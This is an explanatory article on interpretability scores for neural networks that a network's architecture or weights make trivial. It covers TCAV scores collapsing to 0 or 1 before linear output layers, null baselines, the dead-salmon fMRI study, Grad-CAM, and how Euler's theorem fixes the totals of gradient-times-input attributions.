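# Interpretability scores that are fixed by a network's architecture or weights

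## What it means for an interpretability score to be trivial

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of this work produces scores, which are numbers meant to show which pixels of a scan mattered for a diagnosis, how strongly a classifier responds to a concept such as "striped", or how well a hypothesis describes a network's inner workings. Researchers use these scores to debug models, and some use them to check whether a medical classifier relies on the signs a doctor would look for.

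A score is informative only if it could have come out differently. For several widely used scores, a short derivation from the network's design shows that the value could not have varied, or at least not in the way users suppose. The value may be the same for every input, for trained and untrained networks, or for every concept a researcher might study. People call all of these scores "trivial", but they fail for different reasons, and some are still useful.

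### Networks, weights and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) formally define a network as a sequence of functions from one vector space to another. The vector of numbers that a network computes at a layer for a given input is its activation at that layer. The architecture determines the number of layers, their widths and the kind of operation each performs, but not the weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside those operations. Weights usually start out random, and training changes them step by step until the outputs fit the training data, so whatever a network has learned is stored in its weights.

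A classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. In many networks, a linear output layer (strictly, an affine map) computes each logit by multiplying each activation by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant.

Many interpretability scores start from the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes when one nudges each input number and holds the others still. The smallest useful example is a network with a single layer and two inputs:

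y = 3a − 2b

Raising a by one raises y by 3, and raising b by one lowers y by 2, so the gradient is (3, −2). The gradient is the same for every input, whether a and b are both zero or a is 500 and b is −7, because it doesn't depend on a or b. Deeper networks apply nonlinear functions between the linear steps. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With these functions, the gradient generally differs from one input to the next.

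### Attribution scores and concept scores

An attribution score indicates how much an input feature or an internal component contributed to an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the usual result as a vector that divides credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. The simplest method uses the gradient itself as the score, which for an image can be drawn as a heat map, or saliency map. Another method, gradient times input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value. With a = 2 and b = 5, the small model outputs −4, and gradient times input assigns 6 to a and −10 to b.

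Concept scores concern ideas that people have words for and that do not correspond to any single pixel. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, set out the procedure. The researcher collects activations at one layer for examples that show the concept (striped textures, say) and for examples that do not, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. This yields a concept vector v, a direction in activation space that stands for stripes. Then, for each image x of a class such as "zebra", the researcher takes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activation and computes its dot product with v:

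S(x) = gradient of the logit at x · v

A positive S(x) means that a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for that image. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 therefore seems to be a fact about zebra images, that a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for nine in ten of them.

### Analytic reduction

An analytic reduction is a proof that, for a stated architecture, a score equals some simpler quantity. An easy example is SmoothGrad, which aims to produce a cleaner heat map by averaging the gradients for many copies of an input, each with random noise added. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that for a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the weights. In the small model above, the noise has no effect, because a thousand noisy copies would all have the same gradient,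 (3, −2).

A proof that a score is trivial depends on the architecture it assumes. Sarpong and Commey collect several cases in which one attribution method reduces to another, and list the assumptions for each. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation assigns credit backwards from the output, layer by layer. It equals gradient times input in a ReLU network with no added constants, provided that one particular rule is used at every layer. The equality fails if the network has added constants or if the researcher applies different rules at different layers, as practitioners often do.

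Showing that a score reduces to a simpler quantity is a criticism only if people use the score to make claims that the simpler quantity cannot support. Otherwise, the reduction may just be a faster way to compute the same number.

### Three senses of "trivial"

Adebayo and colleagues note that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the data or the model that don't affect its output. A method is unfit for a task if one of its invariances conflicts with what the task requires. This is a good way to sort the senses of "trivial", which differ in what one can change without changing the score.

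An input-independent score stays the same when the inputs change. The gradient of y = 3a − 2b is input-independent, and Aslam and colleagues prove that a TCAV score computed just before a linear output layer is too.

A training-independent score has the same or nearly the same value for trained and untrained weights. An edge detector is the extreme case, because it marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output was strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They also found that at least one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, produced much the same map after they replaced the network's weights with random ones.

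Finally, a score may be equally good for any concept or hypothesis the researcher might test. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm if the function that translates between them is unrestricted. In that case, a perfect match gives no reason to prefer one algorithm over another.

Input-independence and training-independence are easy to confuse, but a score can have either one without the other. An edge detector draws a different map for every photograph, and training has no effect on it. The gradient of a linear model depends on the trained weights but is the same for every input. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this gradient passes their check for sensitivity to the weights, since for an image model it looks like white noise when the weights are random and shows what the model learned when they are trained. A researcher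 who ran only that check would accept a score that cannot distinguish one input from another. Some scores fail in more than one way, as Sutter and colleagues also reached perfect matches on language models with random weights.

### What a score fixed by the weights can still show

Weights are learned, so a score that depends only on the weights can carry a lot of learned information. With different training data, the small model might have become y = a + 4b, with a gradient of (1, 4). The gradient shows how the model responds to its inputs in general, and for a linear model there is hardly anything else to know. Even a score that doesn't depend on training may reveal something about the architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues allow, but it should then be used only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

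An input-independent score gives no information about the inputs it supposedly summarises. Suppose a linear model takes two measurements from a patient's record, a and b, and its coefficient for a is 3. An analyst reports that raising a would raise the output for 100% of 5,000 patients. The analyst has made one observation, that 3 is positive, rather than 5,000 observations that agree. Five thousand rows of random digits would have produced the same 100%. The report also cannot explain why the model gave one patient a high output and another a low one, since both patients have the same gradient.

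There is a further limit, which concerns the weights themselves. It is tempting to read the −2 as a sign that b carries evidence against whatever y measures. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows why this can go wrong even in a linear model. Real inputs mix a signal, which the model should extract, with a distractor, which it should ignore, and the direction of the weight vector depends largely on the distractor. Say that the quantity of interest is s, that d is interference, and that the two measurements are a = s/3 + 2d and b = 3d. Then

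3a − 2b = s + 6d − 6d = s

and the model recovers s exactly. Yet b contains no trace of s. Its weight of −2 is there to subtract the interference that contaminates a. So the gradient correctly describes how the model responds to b, and it is a poor guide to where in the data the signal lies.

### Null models

To estimate how large a score would be if the network had learned nothing relevant, a researcher builds a null model, a system that lacks the property under test but otherwise resembles the original. Null models are also common outside machine learning. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* describes how ecologists can randomise the aspect of interest, such as which animals appear together, while holding everything else constant, such as where the animals were. If a null model differs from the original in many ways at once, the reader cannot tell which difference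 changed the score. For a neural network, the usual null models are the same architecture with random weights and the same architecture trained on shuffled labels.

The null baseline is the score's expected value on the null model. One can find it by simulation, or derive it if an analytic reduction is available. If the two weights of the small model were random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the analyst's figure would be 100% half the time and 0% the other half, so a result of 100% is unsurprising. A randomisation test computes the score on many randomised versions of the model, the data or the labels, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the real score.

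A null baseline can differ from zero, so a statistically significant score still needs to be compared with one. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that can strengthen one visual sign of melanoma at a time, though other signs tend to shift with it. They recorded how far each change moved a classifier's melanoma logit. They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which removes any real link between the images and the diagnosis. These null classifiers also showed significant responses, but the real classifiers' effects were larger. On a common scale, the real classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly as the null ones.

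### The dead salmon

The worry that a method will report findings where there is nothing to find has a famous precedent in brain imaging. Functional MRI divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analyst tests each one for a change in signal during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

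Thresholds of this kind let through one false positive in a thousand tests, so 8,064 tests on pure noise should yield about eight. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. In the journal version of the study, they found that 193 of the 260 relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* had applied such a correction. Later writers have often cited the salmon as proof that functional MRI is unreliable. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present their images, objects that the study's only message was to correct for multiple comparisons.

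*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. In the narrow sense, a dead salmon is a case where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Some cases are as easy to fix as the original. If researchers search a language model with random weights for activations that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews, a few will pass an uncorrected test, but correcting for multiple comparisons should remove them. In the harder cases, the effect is much larger than chance would predict but not unusual for a randomised network. The paper therefore distinguishes estimation errors, which ordinary statistical practice can handle, from cases where researchers measure a different quantity from the one their claim is about.

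Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix the errors that analytic reductions produce, because those errors don't come from noise. The salmon's active voxels were noise, which a stricter threshold removes. But the gradient of y = 3a − 2b is (3, −2) for every patient, so its average over 5,000 patients has a standard error of zero and would pass any threshold. The analyst can instead measure something that varies between patients, or report (3, −2) as a fact about the model and make no claim about the patients.

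## Concept scores read just before a linear output layer

A TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs for which moving a layer's activations slightly toward a concept raises the network's output for that class. At the layer just before a linear output layer, this movement has the same effect on the output for every input, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

### From example pictures to a score

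Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed TCAV so that people with little machine-learning expertise could test any concept they can illustrate. To test for stripes, a researcher needs only photographs of striped things and some random photographs. A linear classifier separates the activations of the two sets, and the concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat decision boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

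For each zebra photograph, the dot product of the gradient with v is a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activation moves along v. Only the derivative's sign affects the TCAV score, so a barely positive derivative counts as much as a large positive one. *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for the software library Captum, describes an option to aggregate the magnitudes instead.

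Any two sets of pictures will yield a vector, even if the "concept" pictures have nothing in common. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time, and run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores. A concept passes if its mean score differs significantly from 0.5, which they treat as the value for a concept with no consistent influence.

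Kim and colleagues had some evidence that the method works. They trained four networks on pictures with captions that were wrong to varying degrees, and the TCAV scores closely followed how much each network relied on the picture. When 50 people looked at saliency maps from two of these networks, they correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Researchers using TCAV choose which layer to test. In their plots for two well-known image classifiers, Kim and colleagues interpreted the scores from layers close to the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction, which would make those layers an attractive choice.

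### Why the score collapses to 0 or 1

The theorem that Aslam and colleagues proved in May 2026 takes only a few lines. Suppose that nothing but a linear output layer follows the chosen layer. The logit for the class is then

logit = w · a + b

where a is the activation, w is the list of weights for that class and b is a constant. Moving the activation from a to a + εv changes the logit by ε(w · v). Dividing by ε gives the directional derivative, w · v, in which a no longer appears. The derivative is therefore the same for every input, and the TCAV score is 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise.

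Take w = (2, −1). If the concept vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), then

w · v = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4

and the score is 1. If it is v = (0.4, 0.9), then

w · v = 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.1

and the score is 0. These two concept vectors are only about 13 degrees apart, which a different batch of random photographs might easily cause. They happen to lie on opposite sides of the line along which the logit stays constant.

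The score still depends on the trained weights, through w, and on the concept photographs, through v. It shows whether the network's weights for "zebra" and the direction for "striped" point to the same side. A test with random weights would miss the collapse, because new weights give a new w. But a score of 1 adds nothing about zebras in particular, because moving the activations towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit by the same amount for a photograph of a bus. Aggregating magnitudes instead of signs doesn't make the score depend on the zebra photographs, since all the magnitudes are equal.

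### Which networks and layers are affected

Convolutional image classifiers compute channels, each a grid of numbers showing where a pattern occurs in the image. Many end with average pooling, which replaces each grid with its mean, followed by a linear output layer. Aslam and colleagues name ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three widely used families of this kind, and the theorem applies to all of them at the pooling layer. After pooling, some of these networks apply dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training only.

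Scores can also be limited to 0 or 1 one layer further back, before the mean is taken, because taking a mean is linear. If each channel's grid has Z positions, raising any entry by 1 changes the logit by that channel's weight divided by Z, whatever the position or image. ResNet and Inception average the output of the last convolutional block directly, so scores from that block are also 0 or 1. The standard DenseNet applies a ReLU between the last dense layer and the pooling step, so scores from that layer can take other values.

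Rahman and colleagues independently found the same thing in an audit of melanoma classifiers. At the last layers of their ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 networks, every run of TCAV gave exactly 0 or 1. When they ran Captum's version with its default settings at the last layer before the output stage, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. The audit also included vision transformers, which rescale each activation vector by its own mean and spread before the output layer. This step is nonlinear, so the theorem does not force their scores to 0 or 1.

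Concept scores for text classifiers often avoid this collapse for a similar reason. RoBERTa, a language model that Aslam and colleagues used to detect toxic comments, has a nonlinear function in the middle of its output stage, so scores computed at the transformer's layers can vary between comments. Aslam and colleagues wanted the collapse for speed, so they had to read the activations inside the output stage, after the nonlinearity.

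### Using class probabilities instead of logits

Kim and colleagues define the score with the logit, as does the documentation of the Xplique software library. Some code may use the probability instead. A comment in TCAV code quoted in the forum thread *Gradient of activation arrays* describes the gradient as pointing in the direction that lowers the class probability. The choice between logit and probability matters because the conversion from one to the other is nonlinear.

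With two classes, the probability p of class 1 depends only on the difference between the two logits, and its derivative along v is

p(1 − p) × (w₁ − w₂) · v

The factor p(1 − p) varies from image to image but is always positive, so the sign is the same for every image and the score is still 0 or 1. It may be the opposite of the logit score. With w₁ = (2, −1), w₂ = (1, 0.5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the push raises the first logit at a rate of 0.4 and the second at a rate of 1.0. The logit score for class 1 is 1, but the probability score is 0 because the second logit rises faster.

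With three or more classes the sign can vary. Write sⱼ for wⱼ · v, the rate at which the push raises the logit of class j. The derivative of the probability of class k is

pₖ × (sₖ − the average of all the sⱼ, weighted by their probabilities)

Adding a third class with w₃ = (0.5, −1) makes the three rates 0.4, 1.0 and −0.5. For an image with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.49, which exceeds 0.4, so the push lowers the probability of class 1. For an image with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 0.19, so the push raises it. The TCAV score for class 1 can now fall between 0 and 1, but it depends only on how the network splits probability between the rival classes for each image. For any set of images, the class with the highest rate still scores 1 and the class with the lowest still scores 0.

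### What the t-test measures

When the score has collapsed, each run contributes a single 0 or 1. The t-test then measures how stable v is by testing whether it falls on the same side of the dividing line more often than chance would predict as the researcher changes the batch of random photographs. The class images don't affect the result, so replacing them with blank pictures would give the same p-value. With 500 runs, a concept passes if v falls on one side about 55% of the time.

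In the E-TCAV experiments, Aslam and colleagues trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 99.35% of blond people wear no necktie. A network might therefore learn to treat a necktie as a sign of non-blond hair. They fitted 30 concept vectors for "necktie" at each layer and scored them on the non-blond class. At the pooling layer, the score was 1.000 ± 0.000 for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, with both of the fitting methods they tried. The zero spread means that all 30 vectors pointed in a direction that increases the non-blond output. It doesn't measure how consistently photographs of non-blond people respond to neckties, because at this layer each vector's effect has the same sign for every photograph.

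One layer earlier, with concept vectors from a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier), ResNet-50 scored 0.967 ± 0.183, exactly the mean and spread of 29 ones and one zero. Inception-v3 scored 0.533 ± 0.507, which matches 16 ones and 14 zeros. This means that all of the non-blond people responded to neckties in 16 runs and none did in the other 14, though a reader could easily take 0.533 to mean that about half of them responded.

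Comparing scores with 0.5 has a further weakness. The repeated runs replace the random photographs but keep the same concept photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random photographs. With a large N, v therefore settles on a fixed direction, even if the "concept" photographs were chosen at random. Unless that direction leaves the logit unchanged, nearly every run gives the same score of 0 or 1, and a meaningless concept passes the test.

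In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) make a safer comparison by using the mean score of a set of random concept vectors as the null value. At a collapsed layer, the random vectors should come from many different arbitrary sets of photographs, because a single set reused in every run could score near 0 or near 1 by luck.

Wenkmann and Garreau also found that the variance of TCAV scores often stops falling as N grows, although the concept vectors keep getting more stable. They attribute this to images whose derivative is so close to zero that tiny changes in the concept vector v flip its sign. Before a linear output layer, all images share one derivative, so its sign flips for the whole class at once.

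### Reading the agreement between layers

Aslam and colleagues use this collapse to save computation. If the score at the pooling layer is a single dot product, a researcher can compute it without running any class images through the network. If earlier layers usually give similar scores, the researcher can use the pooling-layer score for those layers too. Their method, E-TCAV, does this for the last five layers of the network. It cut running time by 13% to 32%, depending on the network and layer, and they consider it especially useful in training procedures that compute concept scores for every batch of data.

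Whether the substitution is sound depends on how well the layers agree. For each concept, their measure of agreement is

1 − |score at the earlier layer − score at the pooling layer|

and they average this over all the concepts tested. They point to values mostly above 0.75 as a sign of strong alignment.

If the pooling layer's score were an independent fair coin flip between 0 and 1, its agreement with the earlier layer's score would average 0.5. For an earlier score of T, the agreement is T when the coin gives 1 and 1 − T when it gives 0, which averages 0.5 for any T. An agreement of 0.75 is therefore halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A small number of concepts can also reach 0.75 by luck. If both layers give only 0s and 1s, four independent comparisons will show an agreement of 0.75 or more in 5 cases out of 16. The ImageNet results rest on one concept, stripes, tested on a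 handful of animal classes.

The figures for ResNet-50 show how agreement changes with distance from the pooling layer. The concept vectors come from SignalCAV, which in effect subtracts the mean activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples.

| Layer, from last to earliest | Faces (CelebA) | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Synthetic shapes (SCDB) | Animals (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
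| layer4.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| layer4.1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 |
| layer4.0 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| layer3.5 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 |
| layer3.4 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 |

Across all three image networks and four image datasets, 45 of the 60 agreement figures for SignalCAV exceed 0.75, compared with 35 of the 60 for support vector machines. Six of the SignalCAV figures fall below 0.5, and the lowest is 0.200, for the last dense layer of DenseNet-121 on the face data. For the toxicity classifier, agreement was 1.000 at all five layers with SignalCAV and between 0.440 and 0.697 with support vector machines.

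The architecture almost guarantees that eight of the 60 figures will be close to 1. The last convolutional block of ResNet or Inception feeds directly into average pooling, and subtracting two mean activations before pooling gives the same result as subtracting them afterward. A SignalCAV vector fitted at that block therefore gives exactly the same derivative as one fitted on the same pictures at the pooling layer. These eight figures range from 0.955 to 1.000, and the small shortfalls probably reflect different random draws of pictures. Of the other 52 figures, 37 exceed 0.75.

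The remaining high figures are informative, because at an earlier layer the direction of the response can differ between images. An agreement close to 1 with a score of 0 or 1 therefore means that nearly all the images responded in the same direction. This held for the face data in ResNet-50 even five layers back. For stripes on ImageNet, however, agreement fell well below chance at the two earliest layers. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the SignalCAV vectors are poorer on this more complex dataset, and they recommend using support vector machines there. With support vector machines, agreement at the same two layers was close to chance, at 0.540 and 0.443.

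Nicolson and colleagues had seen scores for stripes change between layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Near the end of the network, stripes appeared to count towards "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers showed no sensitivity. In a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, two neighbouring layers gave opposite results for the same concept, although it was easy to detect in both. They argue that concept vectors from different layers capture different aspects of a concept, and advise testing several layers. Researchers who rely on E-TCAV's shortcut can't notice such conflicts. The shortcut is a reasonable way to save time on a network whose layers someone has already compared, but it is much harder to justify on a new one.

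### Keeping the size of the effect

The collapse also removes information about the strength of an effect, since w · v = 0.4 and w · v = 40 both give a score of 1. This made concepts hard to rank in the melanoma audit, because several could tie at the maximum. In their own implementation, Rahman and colleagues broke ties using the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the concept vector. Captum doesn't report this cosine, so its ties went to whichever concept came first in the list.

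It also made a network that had learned nothing about melanoma look much like the melanoma classifiers. Rahman and colleagues trained one classifier on shuffled labels and divided its largest TCAV effect by the typical largest effect among the melanoma classifiers. They had set a limit of 0.25 for this ratio in advance, but it was 0.65 at the middle layers and 0.90 at the last layers. The shuffled-label classifier's outputs barely varied between images, but a score that depends only on signs cannot reflect how small that variation was.

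The collapse explains only some of TCAV's failures in that study. Rahman and colleagues also trained 16 control classifiers, each to detect one known concept, and TCAV identified the right concept in 11. Four of the five failures were in vision transformers, to which the theorem does not apply.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a graded one. For each image, it divides the derivative by its standard deviation, which reflects how much the derivative would change if the concept vector were refitted on new examples. It then passes the result through the cumulative normal curve, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. At one setting of the curve's steepness, the output is the probability that the true derivative is positive, under the paper's statistical model. The class score is the average output over images.

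In the worked example, suppose that refitting makes w · v vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then gives 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 and a score of 0.84, while (0.4, 0.9) gives −0.1 / 0.4 = −0.25 and a score of 0.40. The scores now differ moderately instead of jumping from 1 to 0, and 0.40 properly reflects the doubt about the sign. But before a linear output layer, every image has the same derivative and the same standard deviation, so the graded score still doesn't depend on the input. Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on photographs of birds using a nonlinear output stage, where the derivative can differ between images.

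Schnoor and colleagues also disagree with Wenkmann and Garreau on how to use a fixed number of example pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting them into many modest runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend fitting a single vector on all of them, and they prove that, under their model, the smoothed score can then match the multi-run average with no larger variance. Either approach gives a steadier score, but at a collapsed layer that score still depends only on the weights and the concept pictures, so a researcher who wants to learn about zebras should choose a layer with a nonlinearity after it.

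### Grad-CAM in the same architecture

A score built from a constant gradient can still vary between images. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a heat-map method that weights each channel by the gradient of the class logit, averaged over all positions in the channel's grid, and then sums the weighted grids. An appendix proves that, in a network with average pooling and a linear output layer, these channel weights equal the output layer's class weights divided by the number of positions. The channel weights are therefore the same for every image, and the map varies only because the grids do. Scaling the map for display removes the division by the number of positions, which leaves the same map that *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) computed directly from the output layer's weights.

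The map itself still changes with the image, because the method multiplies the constant weights by the activations. Take two channels with class weights (2, −1) and grids of four positions. In one image, the first channel reads (3, 0, 0, 1) and the second reads (0, 2, 0, 0). The map, before scaling, is

2 × (3, 0, 0, 1) − (0, 2, 0, 0) = (6, −2, 0, 2)

In another image, the first channel is (0, 0, 4, 0) and the second is unchanged, so the map is (0, −2, 8, 0). Both images have channel averages of 1 and 0.5, so they have the same logit, 1.5 + b. They also have the same TCAV derivative for any given concept vector. But the map peaks at the first position for the earlier image and at the third for this one.

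## Gradient times input, whose total is set by the architecture

Grad-CAM multiplies a gradient by activations, while gradient times input multiplies it by the input itself. A short theorem shows that several common architectures fix the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, whatever the weights. In one design the sum equals the output, and in another it is zero. The theorem doesn't fix the individual scores, which can still carry information about what the network learned.

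### Scores that add up to the output

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the multiplication with a model of an investor's capital in ten years:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts placed in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar returns more in the second. But someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first. Gradient times input gives the two contributions, 105,000 and 10,000, which add up to C.

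An attribution method is complete if its scores always add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for a baseline. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, often all zeros. Some papers call this property conservation or efficiency.

### Euler's theorem

A function f is homogeneous of degree k if, for every positive number c,

f(cx) = cᵏ f(x)

Doubling all the inputs doubles the output if k = 1, quadruples it if k = 2 and leaves it unchanged if k = 0. Euler's theorem states that, wherever such a function has a gradient ∇f,

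x · ∇f(x) = k f(x)

The left-hand side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. To prove the equation, we differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to c and then set c to 1.

The product ab has degree 2. At a = 3 and b = 4 it equals 12, and a and b each score 12, so the scores total 24, twice the output. The ratio a/b has degree 0. At a = 6 and b = 3 it equals 2, and a scores 2 and b scores −2, so the scores total 0.

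Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove the corresponding results for parts of a network. If two parts each have complete scores, the total for their product is twice the output and the total for their quotient is zero. Some transformer layers multiply two branches together, so Mehri and colleagues halve the gradient there to undo the doubling.

### ReLU networks without added constants

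Multiplying the inputs of a ReLU layer by a positive c multiplies every weighted sum by c, and the ReLU passes that factor on. If the layers have no added constants (also called bias terms), the whole network therefore has degree 1, and its scores add up to its output. Take

f(a, b) = 2 ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(2b − a)

At (4, 1), the first ReLU gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 6. The gradient is (2, −2) and the scores are 8 and −2, which add up to 6. At (1, 4), the output is 7 and the scores are −1 and 8. The scores add up to the output even if the network is untrained. If random numbers, say −5 and 3, replace the output weights 2 and 1, the output at (4, 1) becomes −15 and the scores become −20 and 5.

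Sarpong and Commey list gradient times input as complete only for linear models. That condition is too narrow, because the method is also complete for f, which is not linear.

Even when the total is correct, a feature's score may not match the effect of removing that feature. At (4, 1), setting a to zero lowers the output by 4, from 6 to 2, but a's score is 8. Ancona and colleagues use this kind of comparison in a more demanding test. They remove random sets of n features and check whether the change in output matches the sum of those features' scores. They prove that none of the methods they study can pass for every n unless the model behaves linearly. How closely a method comes to passing on a given network isn't known in advance, so running the test provides information that checking the total doesn't.

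Added constants break the equality between the scores' total and the output. If the first ReLU received a − b − 1 instead, the output at (4, 1) would be 4, but the scores would still add up to 6. The difference is the constant's value times its gradient, −1 × 2 = −2. FullGrad includes these terms, which restores completeness.

### Four methods with one answer

Three other attribution methods look quite different from gradient times input:

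- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in its basic form, divides each unit's share of the output among that unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. (Other rules in this family behave differently, and some nearly ignore the later layers.)
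- DeepLIFT makes a similar division, but of changes from a baseline.

In the ReLU example, all three agree with gradient times input. The gradient is (2, −2) at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (4, 1), so averaging it changes nothing. LRP passes the whole output of 6 to the first ReLU, whose value of 3 is 4 − 1. So a receives 4/3 of 6, or 8, and b receives −1/3 of 6, or −2. With a zero baseline, every unit's reference value is zero, so DeepLIFT divides the output in the same way.

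This holds in general. Ancona and colleagues proved that basic LRP matches gradient times input in ReLU networks. They also showed that basic LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no added constants and its nonlinear functions map zero to zero. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) showed in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that, for a network of degree k ≥ 1 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients scores are the gradient-times-input scores divided by k. For a ReLU network without added constants, the four methods therefore produce the same heat map, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the map is right.

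Hesse and colleagues also measured how much the constants matter. In ordinary versions of three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, gradient times input differed from integrated gradients by 79% to 98% on average. When they trained the same networks without constants, the difference was at most 1.2%, and top-5 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. They regard the equivalence as an advantage, because one gradient then replaces the roughly 128 that integrated gradients needed.

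Completeness is weak evidence for the same reason. *HiLRP* (2026), a paper on explaining vision transformers, offers conservation as a theoretical guarantee and proves it for any weight matrix, including a random one. The proof therefore confirms the method's arithmetic but doesn't show whether the scores reflect anything the network learned. Dividing the output equally among all the pixels would also conserve it. Mehri and colleagues use completeness more modestly, as a check that their code works.

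### LayerNorm and a total of zero

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain a step of degree 0. LayerNorm takes an activation vector, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(ε + Var)

Var is the variance of the entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift usually follow. Without ε, doubling x doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so y stays the same. By Euler's theorem, the scores of the entries of x then add up to zero. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves that LayerNorm's scale invariance is exact only when ε = 0, so in a real network the total is very small rather than zero.

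Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how small. Their Proposition 3.2 can be written as

total before LayerNorm = ε / (ε + Var) × total after LayerNorm

With Var = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the factor is about 0.00001. Scores that add up to 10 after LayerNorm add up to about 0.0001 before it. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse.

Integrated gradients produces scores that add up to the change in output from the baseline when the gradient is averaged exactly along the line from baseline to input. Software approximates this average with a limited number of points, which can miss most of the total because nearly all of the change happens very close to zero. Suppose a linear output layer follows LayerNorm, with the same values of Var and ε. An activation vector shrunk to one-fiftieth of its size already produces about 99% of the final output, so a 50-point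 sum that takes its first gradient there recovers only about 3% of the correct total. Mehri and colleagues prove that any fixed number of points has this weakness.

### Cancellation in the final residual stream

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes the stream as a sum into which every attention head and every neuron of the feed-forward (MLP) layers writes a vector. Just before the output stage, the stream is therefore

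x = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where the u's are all the vectors written into it, including the embedding that represents the input token. A final LayerNorm and a linear output layer turn x into a logit. Let g be the gradient of that logit with respect to x. The direct attribution score of each vector is g · uⱼ, and

g · u₁ + g · u₂ + … + g · uₙ = g · x = 0

with ε ignored. Constants added after LayerNorm make no difference, because they don't depend on x. The sum is also zero for the difference between two logits, for a probability, and for RMSNorm, a common variant that skips the subtraction of the mean.

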